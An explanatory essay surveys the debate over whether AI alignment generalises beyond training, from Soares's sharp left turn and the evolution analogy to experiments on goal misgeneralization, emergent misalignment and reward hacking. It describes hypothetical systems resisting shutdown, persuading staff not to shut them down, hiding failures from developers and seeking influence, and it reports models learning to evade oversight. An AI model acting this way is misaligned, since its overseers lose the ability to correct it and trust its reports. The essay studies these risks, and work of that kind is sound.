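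*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written in 2026 at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with two flawed models. One learns to expect that answers to logarithm problems will nearly always start with the digit 2, because of an accident in its training data. When it later writes a program to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense. The model looks for the error, finds its bad habit and stops relying on it, without help from its developers.

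The other model was supposed to learn to be nice, but its raters also rewarded flattery, so it also learned to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but noticing it doesn't cause a program to crash. Whether it tries to get rid of the desire depends on what else it wants. It might give up the flattery or the niceness, or combine them into a new trait.

Training can leave much of a system's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a system can meet 30 kinds of situation, each with two possible choices, and training covers 20 of them. Even if the system gets all 20 right, it could be following any of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, rules that differ only in the other ten. Its beliefs are similarly undetermined when training ends. But a wrong belief about the physical world will probably cause errors that the system can notice, whereas no comparable feedback rules out the 1,023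 unintended rules of behaviour.

Neural networks tend to learn the simpler of those rules, however, and "never deceive the operators" is simpler than the same rule with a list of exceptions. The Goodfire essay accepts this tendency but doubts that it favours the intended values, because those values don't quite earn the best score. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether it should be solving so many calculus problems. It would then score worse than an AI with some stranger goal that willingly kept solving them. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, as *AGI ruin* points out, so a system that learns exactly what they reward also learns their mistakes.

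Capabilities survive careless training much better than alignment does. If developers meant to train a model on weather data but used Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would learn less about the weather than they had hoped, but it would still become more capable. A similar mistake in honesty training would probably not make the model better aligned in some other way.

### The free parameter

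Soares thinks many kinds of training pull a system toward the same general competence. He describes this competence as an attractor well with "a free parameter", which is the goal the system pursues. A system that can make long plans and recover from mistakes could use those skills to cure a disease or to rig an election. Soares sees no similar force pulling the system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer.

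Restraining the system is a further problem, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and controls plenty of resources. These are called convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for very different ends. *AGI ruin* gives the example of a robot on an errand: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to get itself switched off.

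*AGI ruin* compares training a very capable system to be corrigible with training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Developers could perhaps get that answer on the training problems. But everything else the system knows about numbers implies 444, so the exception would probably not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

The same thing happens at OpenMind, the fictional company whose systems learned to let certain characters remove them from games. Before the sharp left turn, a system only needs a habit of not resisting when one of those characters approaches. Afterwards, it understands that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its aims. It can also think of responses that never came up in a game, such as persuading the staff that no shutdown is necessary. The training against strip-mining fails in the same way if the system's aims require a lot of raw material.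 But the system keeps what it learned about accurate thinking, because accurate beliefs help with any goal.

OpenMind's systems also gave good answers to moral questions. Soares considers this hardly any evidence about alignment either way, because a system can know what people think is right without caring about it. In a second post, about other researchers' plans, Soares says that developers have basically no idea how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truthfulness would be harder still, because diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice, while a definition of truthfulness has to cover what the operators understood and which omissions would mislead them.

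### Would a goal change once learned?

The free parameter means that competence doesn't determine a system's goal, but it doesn't follow that an existing goal will change as the system becomes more competent. For example, medical training teaches people many ways to poison someone, but it doesn't usually make them want to.

Instrumental goals may even help to keep a good goal in place. A system that cares about honesty has a reason to protect that concern, because it would probably be less honest if it stopped caring. A system that wanted diamonds would protect that desire for the same reason. A system's goal could therefore be open before training and more or less fixed afterwards.

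Soares says that the leap in capabilities *reveals* the alignment to be shallow. On this reading, OpenMind's system never had the goal of letting the staff shut it down. It had a habit that was compatible with many different aims, and no game gave it a good enough reason to break the habit. Its goal was wrong from the beginning and doesn't change at the turn. One reply is that developers could therefore, in principle, find the fault while the system is still weak, by testing unusual situations or examining the model's internal workings. Soares expects their tests to miss it, but that claim about the tests doesn't follow from the free parameter.

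The comparison with arithmetic is also incomplete, because the claim that 222 + 222 = 555 contradicts the rest of arithmetic, whereas accepting shutdown conflicts only with aims that a shutdown would frustrate. A system whose strongest desire was for its operators to be able to correct it would face much less conflict. MIRI's failure to find a formula is some evidence that such a desire is hard to make fully consistent. But trained systems are not perfectly consistent agents. People aren't either, and some still step down from powerful jobs when their terms end.

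Soares considers a related objection, that it may be easy to get an AI to defer to its operators. An AI doesn't have to understand the finer points of ethics to work out that its operators don't want it to kill everyone. He agrees that deference is probably much easier to teach than all of human values. But he says the objection doesn't explain how to make the AI act on that understanding, or how to keep it doing so after the turn. It is fair to ask for a method, but the lack of a guaranteed one doesn't mean that ordinary training will fail.

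### Karnofsky and Soares on self-reflection

A system's goals could really change if it thought hard about what it wanted. Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a long exchange with Soares about this in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed before publication. They discussed a hypothetical training method that Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed relatively safe. Developers build a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it can do the work of the best alignment researchers. They then train it further, in about ten rounds, to act exactly as one human researcher, Alice, would.

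Both men think a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. They also agree that an imperfect one would be dangerous only if it were powerful, pursued convergent instrumental goals and did not reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions, such as releasing a bioweapon.

Soares expects the model to learn to pursue instrumental goals long before it learns Alice's restraint. At first it learns shallow facts, such as her favourite colour, or that she moves on to another neuron when she finishes examining one. Eventually it has to predict what she does in situations nobody has faced before. Suppose she has decoded every neuron and has to work out how they fit together. A model that has learned only her routines might decode the first neuron again. To do better, it has to learn more general patterns, such as asking what the project is for and removing obstacles. People do these things constantly,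 so the training text is full of examples.

The text contains much less evidence about why Alice behaves decently. If she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. The model could therefore predict nearly everything she does while being wrong about her motives.

The danger comes when the model starts doing original research and repeatedly re-examines its goals. People who do this sometimes decide that they never cared about one thing, only about another. Soares thinks it is hard to adjust a research plan to fit one's goals without sometimes adjusting the goals too. After many rounds of this, the model could be far from anything in its training. It would correct its research mistakes because they would tend to hinder its work, but nothing would prompt it to correct flaws in its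 restraint.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one researcher described spending several weeks trying to prove a result before becoming convinced that it was false. The researcher then asked why the result had seemed worth having and how else to get the same benefit. Suppose an AI has to find a way to make AI systems corrigible and discovers that the original idea is impossible. If it asks the same questions, it will look for a substitute, and it may find one that satisfies its own goal but not its developers' intentions. The researcher still gave the argument much less weight than Soares does, because having good new ideas seemed a bigger part of research than abandoning bad ones.

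Karnofsky suspects that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being fairly stupid in other ways and without reflecting much on its goals. He also points out that the AI only needs to avoid egregiously awful actions, not have perfect values, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough for that.

He believes Soares is about 85% confident in the argument, and thinks someone who had considered it in much more detail than he himself has could reach perhaps 70%. Soares says much of his confidence comes from an imaginary game he plays against himself. One side proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, the other names a training example that would have corrected it, and the first side looks for something subtler. The exercise is useful, but 85% seems high when the same person plays both sides and nothing outside the game decides who has won.

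Karnofsky also suggests what should change each man's mind. He thinks Soares should reconsider if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, makes the main contribution to a truly original piece of alignment research. Karnofsky would reconsider if AI systems often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Open-ended alignment research would be a better test of Soares's fear than AI's recent successes in mathematics, which don't settle the matter because a proof has a fixed target and gives an AI little reason to ask what the project is for.

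Karnofsky treats this as separate from his other main disagreement with Soares, over whether a sharp left turn will put AI far ahead of its supervisors. Reflection could therefore unsettle an AI's goals without a jump in capabilities. If this happened to many companies' systems over several years, the result would look more like a gradual failure story.

### Judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. He got the idea from a remark in a paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured that reward models usually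 generalize better than the models they score.

Millidge thinks this is because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof generally takes much less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, and whether they have it, long before they are good at getting it. Byrnes illustrates this by saying he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is definitely against making one. If people can teach an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

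He finds support for this in how developers build reward models. They often add only a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, and they have never had to put much effort into training the added part. The large model has apparently learned most of what it needs to judge outcomes. This makes sense, because people write about their values all the time, and a model trained on their writing learns about those values along with everything else.

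Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when pursuing them. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and avoid it. It will miss some opportunities, but it will usually be safe. An AI trying to accomplish something difficult has to explore, so it can't avoid everything it is unsure about.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks advanced AI won't understand what people want. But Soares already assumes it will, since OpenMind's systems do well on moral questions. He doubts that this understanding will control what the system does. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an agent. He also accepts that a model trained directly against a weaker reward model could find and exploit its mistakes. A sudden jump in capabilities would make this more likely, because the reward model would fall further behind.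 Developers could build a new reward model on top of the more capable system, but they would need time and would have to trust what that system had learned.

Judging an outcome is also different from judging a plan. Anyone can object to a super-plague, but someone might approve a plan for a new vaccine laboratory without noticing the step that leads to a super-plague. *AGI ruin* argues that people won't be able to foresee all the results of a very capable AI's plans. A judge who can't spot the essays Pope describes, which only sound insightful, may also miss a plan that only looks aligned.

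### Upgrades and continued training

Pope is optimistic about alignment partly because current alignment techniques seem to keep working when they are combined with recent advances in capabilities. He lists eight techniques, including learning from human feedback, and eleven advances. The advances include a better way to choose a model's size for a given amount of computing power and a method that lets a model look things up while it writes. He doesn't expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 possible pairings of a technique with an advance.

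He does expect some interference. For example, if developers train a model to look things up, the settings they had used for human feedback might no longer work well. But they could find new settings by ordinary engineering and keep the technique. He adds that the researchers who made these advances weren't trying to keep alignment techniques working, so a little effort should reduce the problem further. His main exception is interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because a new kind of network may need new tools.

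Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. He thinks a model gets its values much more from its data than from its design, so changing the version of gradient descent, for instance, would have little effect on how nice the model is. But if each new model learns from the output of the last, its values could drift in ways that are hard to predict. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

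The 88 pairs are predictions, not test results, and Pope himself says it is very important to start measuring. A larger problem is that all eleven advances are modest changes that humans made to how they train or run models. If alignment survives these, it can withstand some improvements, but it might still fail after a much larger change. The difference between training and later situations does seem to matter, since OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of one kind of alignment training faded as the tests became less like the training.

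Christiano questions whether alignment has to survive one very large change. He expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities rise. Alignment would then only have to carry over from each version to the next, and further training could correct whatever went wrong.

Soares replies to a similar argument in an invented conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The imaginary Hebbar says that every step of training teaches a system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to aim for, so with the right training signal it would become capable and aligned together. Soares answers that this is true only of abilities the system gains from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from textbooks rather than genes, and he expects an AI to gain many abilities outside gradient descent too. An AI that worked out a much better way of planning in the middle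 of a long task could start using it immediately, without a training step that also shaped its values.

Even if the gains come from training, continued training helps only if developers notice the failures. Suppose capabilities rise over ten rounds and alignment has a 5% chance of failing in each. Without corrections, alignment has about a 60% chance of lasting through all ten. If developers find and repair nine failures out of ten, that chance rises to about 95%. But an AI that hides its failures could bring it back down toward 60%, and training that punishes only visible failures may encourage hiding. This problem appears in Part II of Christiano's own story, where systems learn to seem nice because it brings them influence.

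### Byrnes on what divides the two sides

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces the dispute to different assumptions about how much an AI does by itself. Optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motive can guide it through many different situations. Pessimists doubt that the motive will stay robust once the AI can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without help. Such an AI keeps changing its own situation, because each discovery gives it new options and sometimes new concepts.

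An AI's capabilities should survive these changes, since the scientific method works as well for modern biotechnology as it did for seventeenth-century physics. Its motives may not, because they depend on concepts the AI keeps revising. For example, an AI that has learned never to harm people might discover how to copy human minds onto computers. It would then have to decide whether pausing or deleting a copy counts as harm, and its training might not contain an answer.

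One reason for optimism is that humans will take part in every step, so they can give feedback on whatever they and the AI discover. Byrnes agrees that people use LLMs this way and is glad they do, but he expects someone to build systems that can work without people. He therefore objects to plans that rely on AI to do most alignment research. AI tools might make human researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require more autonomous AI, and so would come only after the dangerous transition. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development, still under human supervision, but this doesn't settle whether he is right about how much AI can contribute before that transition.

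Optimists could also say that good motives will persist even if the AI works alone. They would expect an AI studying proteins to use its creativity on proteins, not on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own urges. Byrnes asks what would keep it focused on proteins. He mentions Soares's argument about self-reflection but isn't sure he accepts it. For now, he thinks this step is neither fine by default nor doomed.

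He also worries about obedient AI because people sometimes want dangerous things. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that could escape from a laboratory, and an AI that simply followed their preferences wouldn't stop them. An AI that talked them out of it would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get just by learning what they prefer. Millidge's argument would then no longer apply.

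The remaining reason for optimism is that developers can design an AI's motives, for example by finding a suitable concept inside the model and making it the AI's goal. Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to cause human extinction. The goal would have to stay the same through an unlimited series of new ideas, without later correction, and there is no precedent for that. He leans toward pessimism, "although who knows". But he sets this high standard because he wants a plan that leads to a good long-term future. Developers who only wanted to prevent egregious actions for the next few years, as Karnofsky suggests, could keep supervising the AI and correct it when necessary.

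Byrnes also describes an option he calls a cop-out: developers could give AI systems social and moral drives like those of humans, then accept whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection. People already do something similar when they leave the future to their children. Developers would not have to predict how an AI's values will develop, but they would have to give up the aim of controlling those values.

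A commenter thought Byrnes had missed two reasons for hope: LLMs learn about human wishes in enormous detail, and if progress is gradual, developers can fix problems in each generation before the next. Byrnes replied that the behaviour of current LLMs can't settle the question, because they don't yet learn in the open-ended way that worries him. The commenter agreed that current LLMs would be a poor guide to what happens after a real discontinuity, but would be surprised if alignment failed without warning during continuous progress. Byrnes would bet that the transition to open-ended learning will take longer than a single training run. In that case, there should be systems that can learn this way only a little, and developers could check whether those systems' motives change as their ideas do.

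## Does human evolution show that alignment fails to carry over?

Nobody has yet seen an AI system go through a sharp left turn, so Soares and Yudkowsky argue from humans, a species they think went through one. Natural selection has always favoured whatever left more copies of our ancestors' genes. It produced people who want food, sex, company and beautiful views, but hardly any of them care about their inclusive genetic fitness.

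For a long time this made no practical difference. An ape that eats when it is hungry and mates when it feels like it will usually leave descendants, and it couldn't pursue genetic fitness on purpose because it has no concept of a gene. When humans became able to reason about genes, they didn't start choosing meals and partners for the sake of genetic fitness. They kept their old desires and found new ways to satisfy them, such as sex with contraception. Soares thinks AI training could go the same way, giving a system desires that lead to good behaviour only until it has better ways to satisfy them.

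### Soares's two claims

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates a modest claim from a stronger one. The modest claim is that people don't literally maximize their genetic fitness and often trade it for other things. He tests this by imagining offers that a real fitness maximizer would accept. One offer would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. It would also make you just attractive enough to offset any potential partners put off by your lost taste for art. In a harsher version, someone would kill you and use your atoms to build a thing that spreads your genes as well as those atoms can. A fitness maximizer would consider this nearly the best possible offer, but most people would be horrified.

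One reader replied that this agrees with 35 years of evolutionary psychology. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that people make decisions by maximizing fitness. They proposed instead that people have many separate adaptations, which respond to things like food, mates and kin that usually correlated with fitness in the past.

The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Although parents' love for their children seems close to caring about their genes, Soares expects that most would still love a child who gave up its genome for a silicon body. He thinks a mismatch between an AI's aims and human values would also grow once the AI started optimizing hard, because similar aims can have very different ideal outcomes. He accepts that this stronger claim is more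 open to argument.

### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a wider readership in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution as a cautionary tale. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter addresses the natural thought that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way should end up with friendly AIs.

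One of the book's examples is sucralose. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, and their descendants satisfied it with a sweetener that provides almost no energy. The book describes the link between an AI's training and its eventual desires as "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". This is a claim about what will probably happen, so it isn't enough for the analogy to show that training can go wrong.

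In Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book is closer to an extended metaphor than an argument, with no clear premises or theory that data could disprove. A critical essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, sets out premises for the evolution argument. In its version, evolution is like a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Humans don't want to minimize evolution's loss function, so AIs won't want to minimize theirs. In this form, the argument rests on a single case, and most objections to it are about whether that case resembles AI training or was really a failure.

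### Separate training runs

Pope denies that humans are an example of a system that behaved well in training and differently afterwards. The argument treats prehistoric Africa as the training environment and the modern world as deployment, but people alive today did not learn in prehistoric Africa. They learn from birth and throughout their lives, from rewards and from predictions that turn out wrong. By Pope's account, a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs of the same system on different data. Their different behavior is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show what happens when one trained model is used in new conditions. He thinks the way individual people learn is a much better guide to AI.

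This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument, because a model with fixed weights is not much like a baby born into a new environment. But selection shaped the genes that build our innate drives, and those genes did carry over from one environment to the other. Something similar could happen to developers who designed a training method that gave good results on one set of data and reused it years later on very different data. Unlike evolution, they could test the new model before releasing it.

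The objection is also weaker for AI systems that keep learning as they work, as Byrnes expects future ones to do. They would continue to develop in conditions that their developers had not seen. Something like this happens within a single human life. When people move from a village without casinos to a city full of them, some become gamblers and many don't. Pope's preferred comparison therefore doesn't clearly favour either side.

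### Whether fitness was ever the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection never had one constant target. England's peppered moths were mostly light until factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see. Selection then favoured dark moths, and once the air was cleaner it favoured light ones again. People describe both changes as selection for fitness, though the word referred to dark colouring in the first and light colouring in the second.

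Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes light moths and starts with 36 light ones, 48 of an in-between colour and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the light moths, three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones reproduce, and each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene for colour. The light version of the gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, which is a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was trying to get light moths rather than fit ones, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favoured each version of the gene.

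On this view, we should ask whether people still have the traits that selection favoured, such as caring about their children. Sotala thinks they mostly do. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

He also doubts that contraception was a turning point, because people limited family size long before it, often by killing or neglecting newborns. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have generally wanted fewer children than farmers, whose children could soon do useful work. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things. An AI trained only to follow human values would have fewer competing desires, so its alignment might carry over even better.

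A commenter answered that moths don't change colour at random. Selection favours whichever colour helps them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe its target better than either colour does. The commenter added that the argument from evolution doesn't depend on new desires appearing, because old ones can have new effects. An AI that wants something strange might please people only because they can switch it off, then behave very differently once they can't. Another commenter pointed out that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since pregnancy puts such a heavy burden on the mother.

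In reply, Sotala separated a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He agrees with the weak version, which is that a drive isn't tied to the purpose it originally served, so nobody should assume it will keep serving that purpose in new conditions. The strong version, which he rejects, is that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable. Ancient people couldn't eradicate a disease, for example, but he thinks they would have understood why we wanted to and might have cheered our doctors.

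For AI, a lot depends on whether developers reward the trait they want or something that tends to accompany it. An AI rewarded for honesty will stay honest if it keeps the trait it learned, but one rewarded for giving answers that human raters believe could keep that trait just as reliably and still deceive people.

Soares had already considered and accepted the point that evolution doesn't really want anything. He doesn't find it reassuring, because an AI might conclude that humans don't have clear goals either.

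### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges evolution by its results. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 for copying their genes, on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. The equivalent of an AI catastrophe would be extinction, which scores zero, so he considers the human brain an enormous success for alignment. He says Soares criticizes the design because people don't consciously pursue fitness, but ignores how well it works. He adds that if intelligence often caused species to stop reproducing, we should have found evidence of this, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants.

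The missing ruins are weak evidence, because intelligence may be rare. We also have only one species to learn from, and Cannell acknowledges that we wouldn't be here if our own ancestors had died out in this way.

People also have far fewer children than they could. Some sperm donors have hundreds. A commenter on Sotala's essay estimated that donating over the internet costs about $125 a time and has roughly a 10% chance of leading to a pregnancy, or about $1,250 per pregnancy. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would spend his savings on this, but hardly anyone does. Cannell replies that evolution produces many different individuals, most of whom fail, so only the result for the species matters.

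Other commenters objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and such a gene can spread even if it makes the whole species less fertile and eventually wipes it out. So a large population doesn't prove success. Cannell thinks this makes no difference to his argument, because humans haven't failed by any reasonable measure.

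The commenters also disagreed about falling birth rates. One cited a world average of 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Another pointed out that people with the most choice tend to have the fewest children. If this continued, selection would eventually favour people who wanted more children, and birth rates might recover. AI developers can't count on a similar correction, because if an AI permanently escaped their control, they would have no later generation to select from.

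Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), where natural selection favours anything that tends to exist, including ideas and rocks. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which is surprisingly good for a species driven by crude urges. But one commenter replied that people unsurprisingly want survival and expansion, since these help with almost any goal. An AI might survive equally well without doing anything its developers wanted.

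A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* said that humans are much better at producing babies than chance would predict, but much worse than they could be. Whether that counts as aligned or misaligned depends partly on interpretation.

### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano thinks natural selection is a poor comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding instead and imagines a programme to breed humans for friendliness and corrigibility. He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely have both traits across the range of human behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until people were far more capable than present humans. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also thinks people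 could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were still docile.

Evolution also did nothing to prepare people for new environments. Christiano points out that developers can train an AI on situations where the goal they want conflicts with other goals it might have learned, or where nobody seems to be watching.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the book, compares gradient descent to dog breeding. In about 10,000 years with humans, dogs have developed a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower stress levels than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts each weight directly instead of waiting for useful mutations. It can also teach a model complicated concepts such as human welfare, which no breeder could put into a dog's genes, and connect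 them at least partly to the model's behaviour.

Still, the essay doesn't treat dogs as proof that everything would turn out well, because superintelligent dogs might build a paradise for themselves and replace humans with ideal owners who loved them more and played with them more.

One critic complained that the book's chapter on evolution doesn't answer the breeding objection. A MIRI staff member, speaking personally and not for Yudkowsky or Soares, responded with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection gave tigers good camouflage while also making them bright orange, which the prey don't notice. Similarly, people who bred pugs for their looks also gave them breathing problems. On this view, training controls only what developers know to check, and an AI can vary in many more ways than a dog can.

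The critic answered that neural networks favour simple patterns, so the question is whether the simplest pattern that fits the training data is the intended one. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, an imaginary dialogue about the same dispute, argues from experience that developers routinely train AI systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them.

Breeding shows that deliberate selection can make animals friendlier. But nobody has bred an animal that could outwit its breeders, so Christiano's prediction about smarter animals is untested. A dog with a hidden flaw in its temperament might bite someone, but it can't plan how to keep people from noticing the flaw.

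### Ev and her humans

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he instead uses a story in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have high genetic fitness but has no way to make them want it explicitly, so she gives them innate drives and a powerful ability to learn. For example, injuries hurt, and sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves.

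When Ev returns in 2025, people have opinions about the position of Jupiter and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Other species she designed, such as wasps and trees, had sometimes behaved unexpectedly when their surroundings changed. Humans surprise her the most because they transformed their own surroundings.

In this analogy, Ev represents AI programmers, and the learning people do in their lifetimes represents an AI's training. Ev's long absence represents a period in which AI systems invent things and act without detailed human approval. Byrnes also says that inventions such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl satisfy innate drives more directly than anything before them, which looks like a slow drift toward reward hacking. He stresses that individuals often resist this, as he does when he chooses not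 to take cocaine.

The story avoids several objections. Ev has a goal, unlike natural selection. She also designs a learning system deliberately, as AI developers do, instead of testing random changes over many generations. Nor does Byrnes need to decide whether humans turned out well. If people replaced their DNA with some other molecule, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on exactly what she had wanted, but she would be surprised either way. His point is that AI developers might be surprised too. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that alignment will fail, because a surprise need not be a disaster.

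Pope's objection about separate training runs still partly holds. At 20 years per generation, Ev was away for 5,000 generations, and each person started learning from scratch in a world that earlier people had changed. An AI that learned continuously for years would be a single run, so it might keep its early values better than a civilization does. Byrnes could answer that a civilization also learns continuously, but its members don't have to keep their grandparents' values.

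Some readers may think Ev should have foreseen many of these surprises. Byrnes hopes AI programmers will do better, but he expects some to be careless. He says the AI scientist Yann LeCun keeps proposing innate drives for AI that would obviously lead it to callously seek power.

More importantly, Ev never supervised anyone, whereas AI developers can test a system before they release it, study its inner workings and monitor it afterwards. Byrnes doesn't expect advance testing to give much confidence, because he has seen plenty of human behaviour and still can't predict what humanity will be like in the future. But he agrees that supervision during use "really changes the mental image".

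If Ev had visited once a generation, she would have had 5,000 chances to adjust people's drives and could have dealt with contraception while it was still rare. Her visits would have helped only while she understood what people were doing and they couldn't stop her. The story is therefore most relevant to AI systems that work with little supervision, but it doesn't show whether developers will allow systems to work that way.

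### What a single species can show

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes argued that evolution proves that rewarding a system for something doesn't guarantee the system will explicitly want it. He said evolution also refutes the opposite extreme, that a system can never want what it was rewarded for, because somebody almost certainly does want to maximize their genetic fitness. Evolution doesn't settle the disputed question, which is how likely an AI is to fail catastrophically at its intended goal if its developers take no particular precautions. Byrnes thinks Soares might put this probability above 90%. His own rough estimate is 50% for the kind of AI he expects, based on how such an AI would learn rather than on evolution.

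The philosopher Will MacAskill takes a similar view in his review of the book. He thinks evolution is a fine way to show a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but a bad way to show how hard alignment is. One defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misstated its argument.

If we use human evolution to estimate how likely alignment is to fail to carry over, the answer depends entirely on how we classify that single case, which is what people have been arguing about. Laplace's rule of succession estimates an unknown probability from a few trials. Here, the estimated chance of failure is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. With no trials, the estimate is 1/2, and it stays there if evolution is too different from AI training to count. If humans count as one failure, it rises to 2/3, and if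 they count as one success, as Cannell believes, it falls to 1/3.

Even the 2/3 figure would apply to a process without foresight or supervision, and AI developers have some of both. Evolution shows that a system can become very capable without adopting the goal that shaped it, but it can't justify a figure like 90% for AI. Anyone that confident has to rely mainly on other arguments, such as the general one that experience corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals.

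## What experiments on AI systems show about alignment under new conditions

Researchers can train two copies of an AI system with one difference between them and compare the results, which they can't do with human evolution. Alignment broke down outside the training conditions in some of these experiments and extended well beyond them in others.

### A coin at the end of the level

In an early experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a simple platform game using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. When the researchers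 moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it kept heading for the right-hand end.

Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its designers meant. This is a small example of Soares's free parameter. In the new levels, the agent kept its skill but did not pursue the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

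But the agent did not become more capable when the coin moved. It had the wrong goal all along, and its designers could find this out by moving the coin. The coin game is also a poor guide to language models, because they have a great deal of information about what people want. The agent had no information about people, so it could not work out what they wanted.

### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned already trained language models on code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, models that learn a narrow kind of misbehaviour can go on to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. One explanation is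 that a model learns many characters from human writing, and training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out a character that behaves badly in general.

Fine-tuning could also cause erratic behaviour by damaging the model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the content of the training answers mattered much more than lost capability. It compares each misbehaving model with a control that had the same settings and random seed but different training answers. Both should lose about the same amount of capability, yet the misbehaving models changed more. Loss of capability explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour, and almost none of the variation in flattery or discrimination.

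Training a model to misbehave in minor ways can also make it misbehave in more serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to reward hack on tasks where this did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When they trained models only on tasks without any oversight, hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so more capable models may generalize bad behavior further. But the researchers compared only two models, and the tasks had similar structures, so the new conditions were not very different from those in training.

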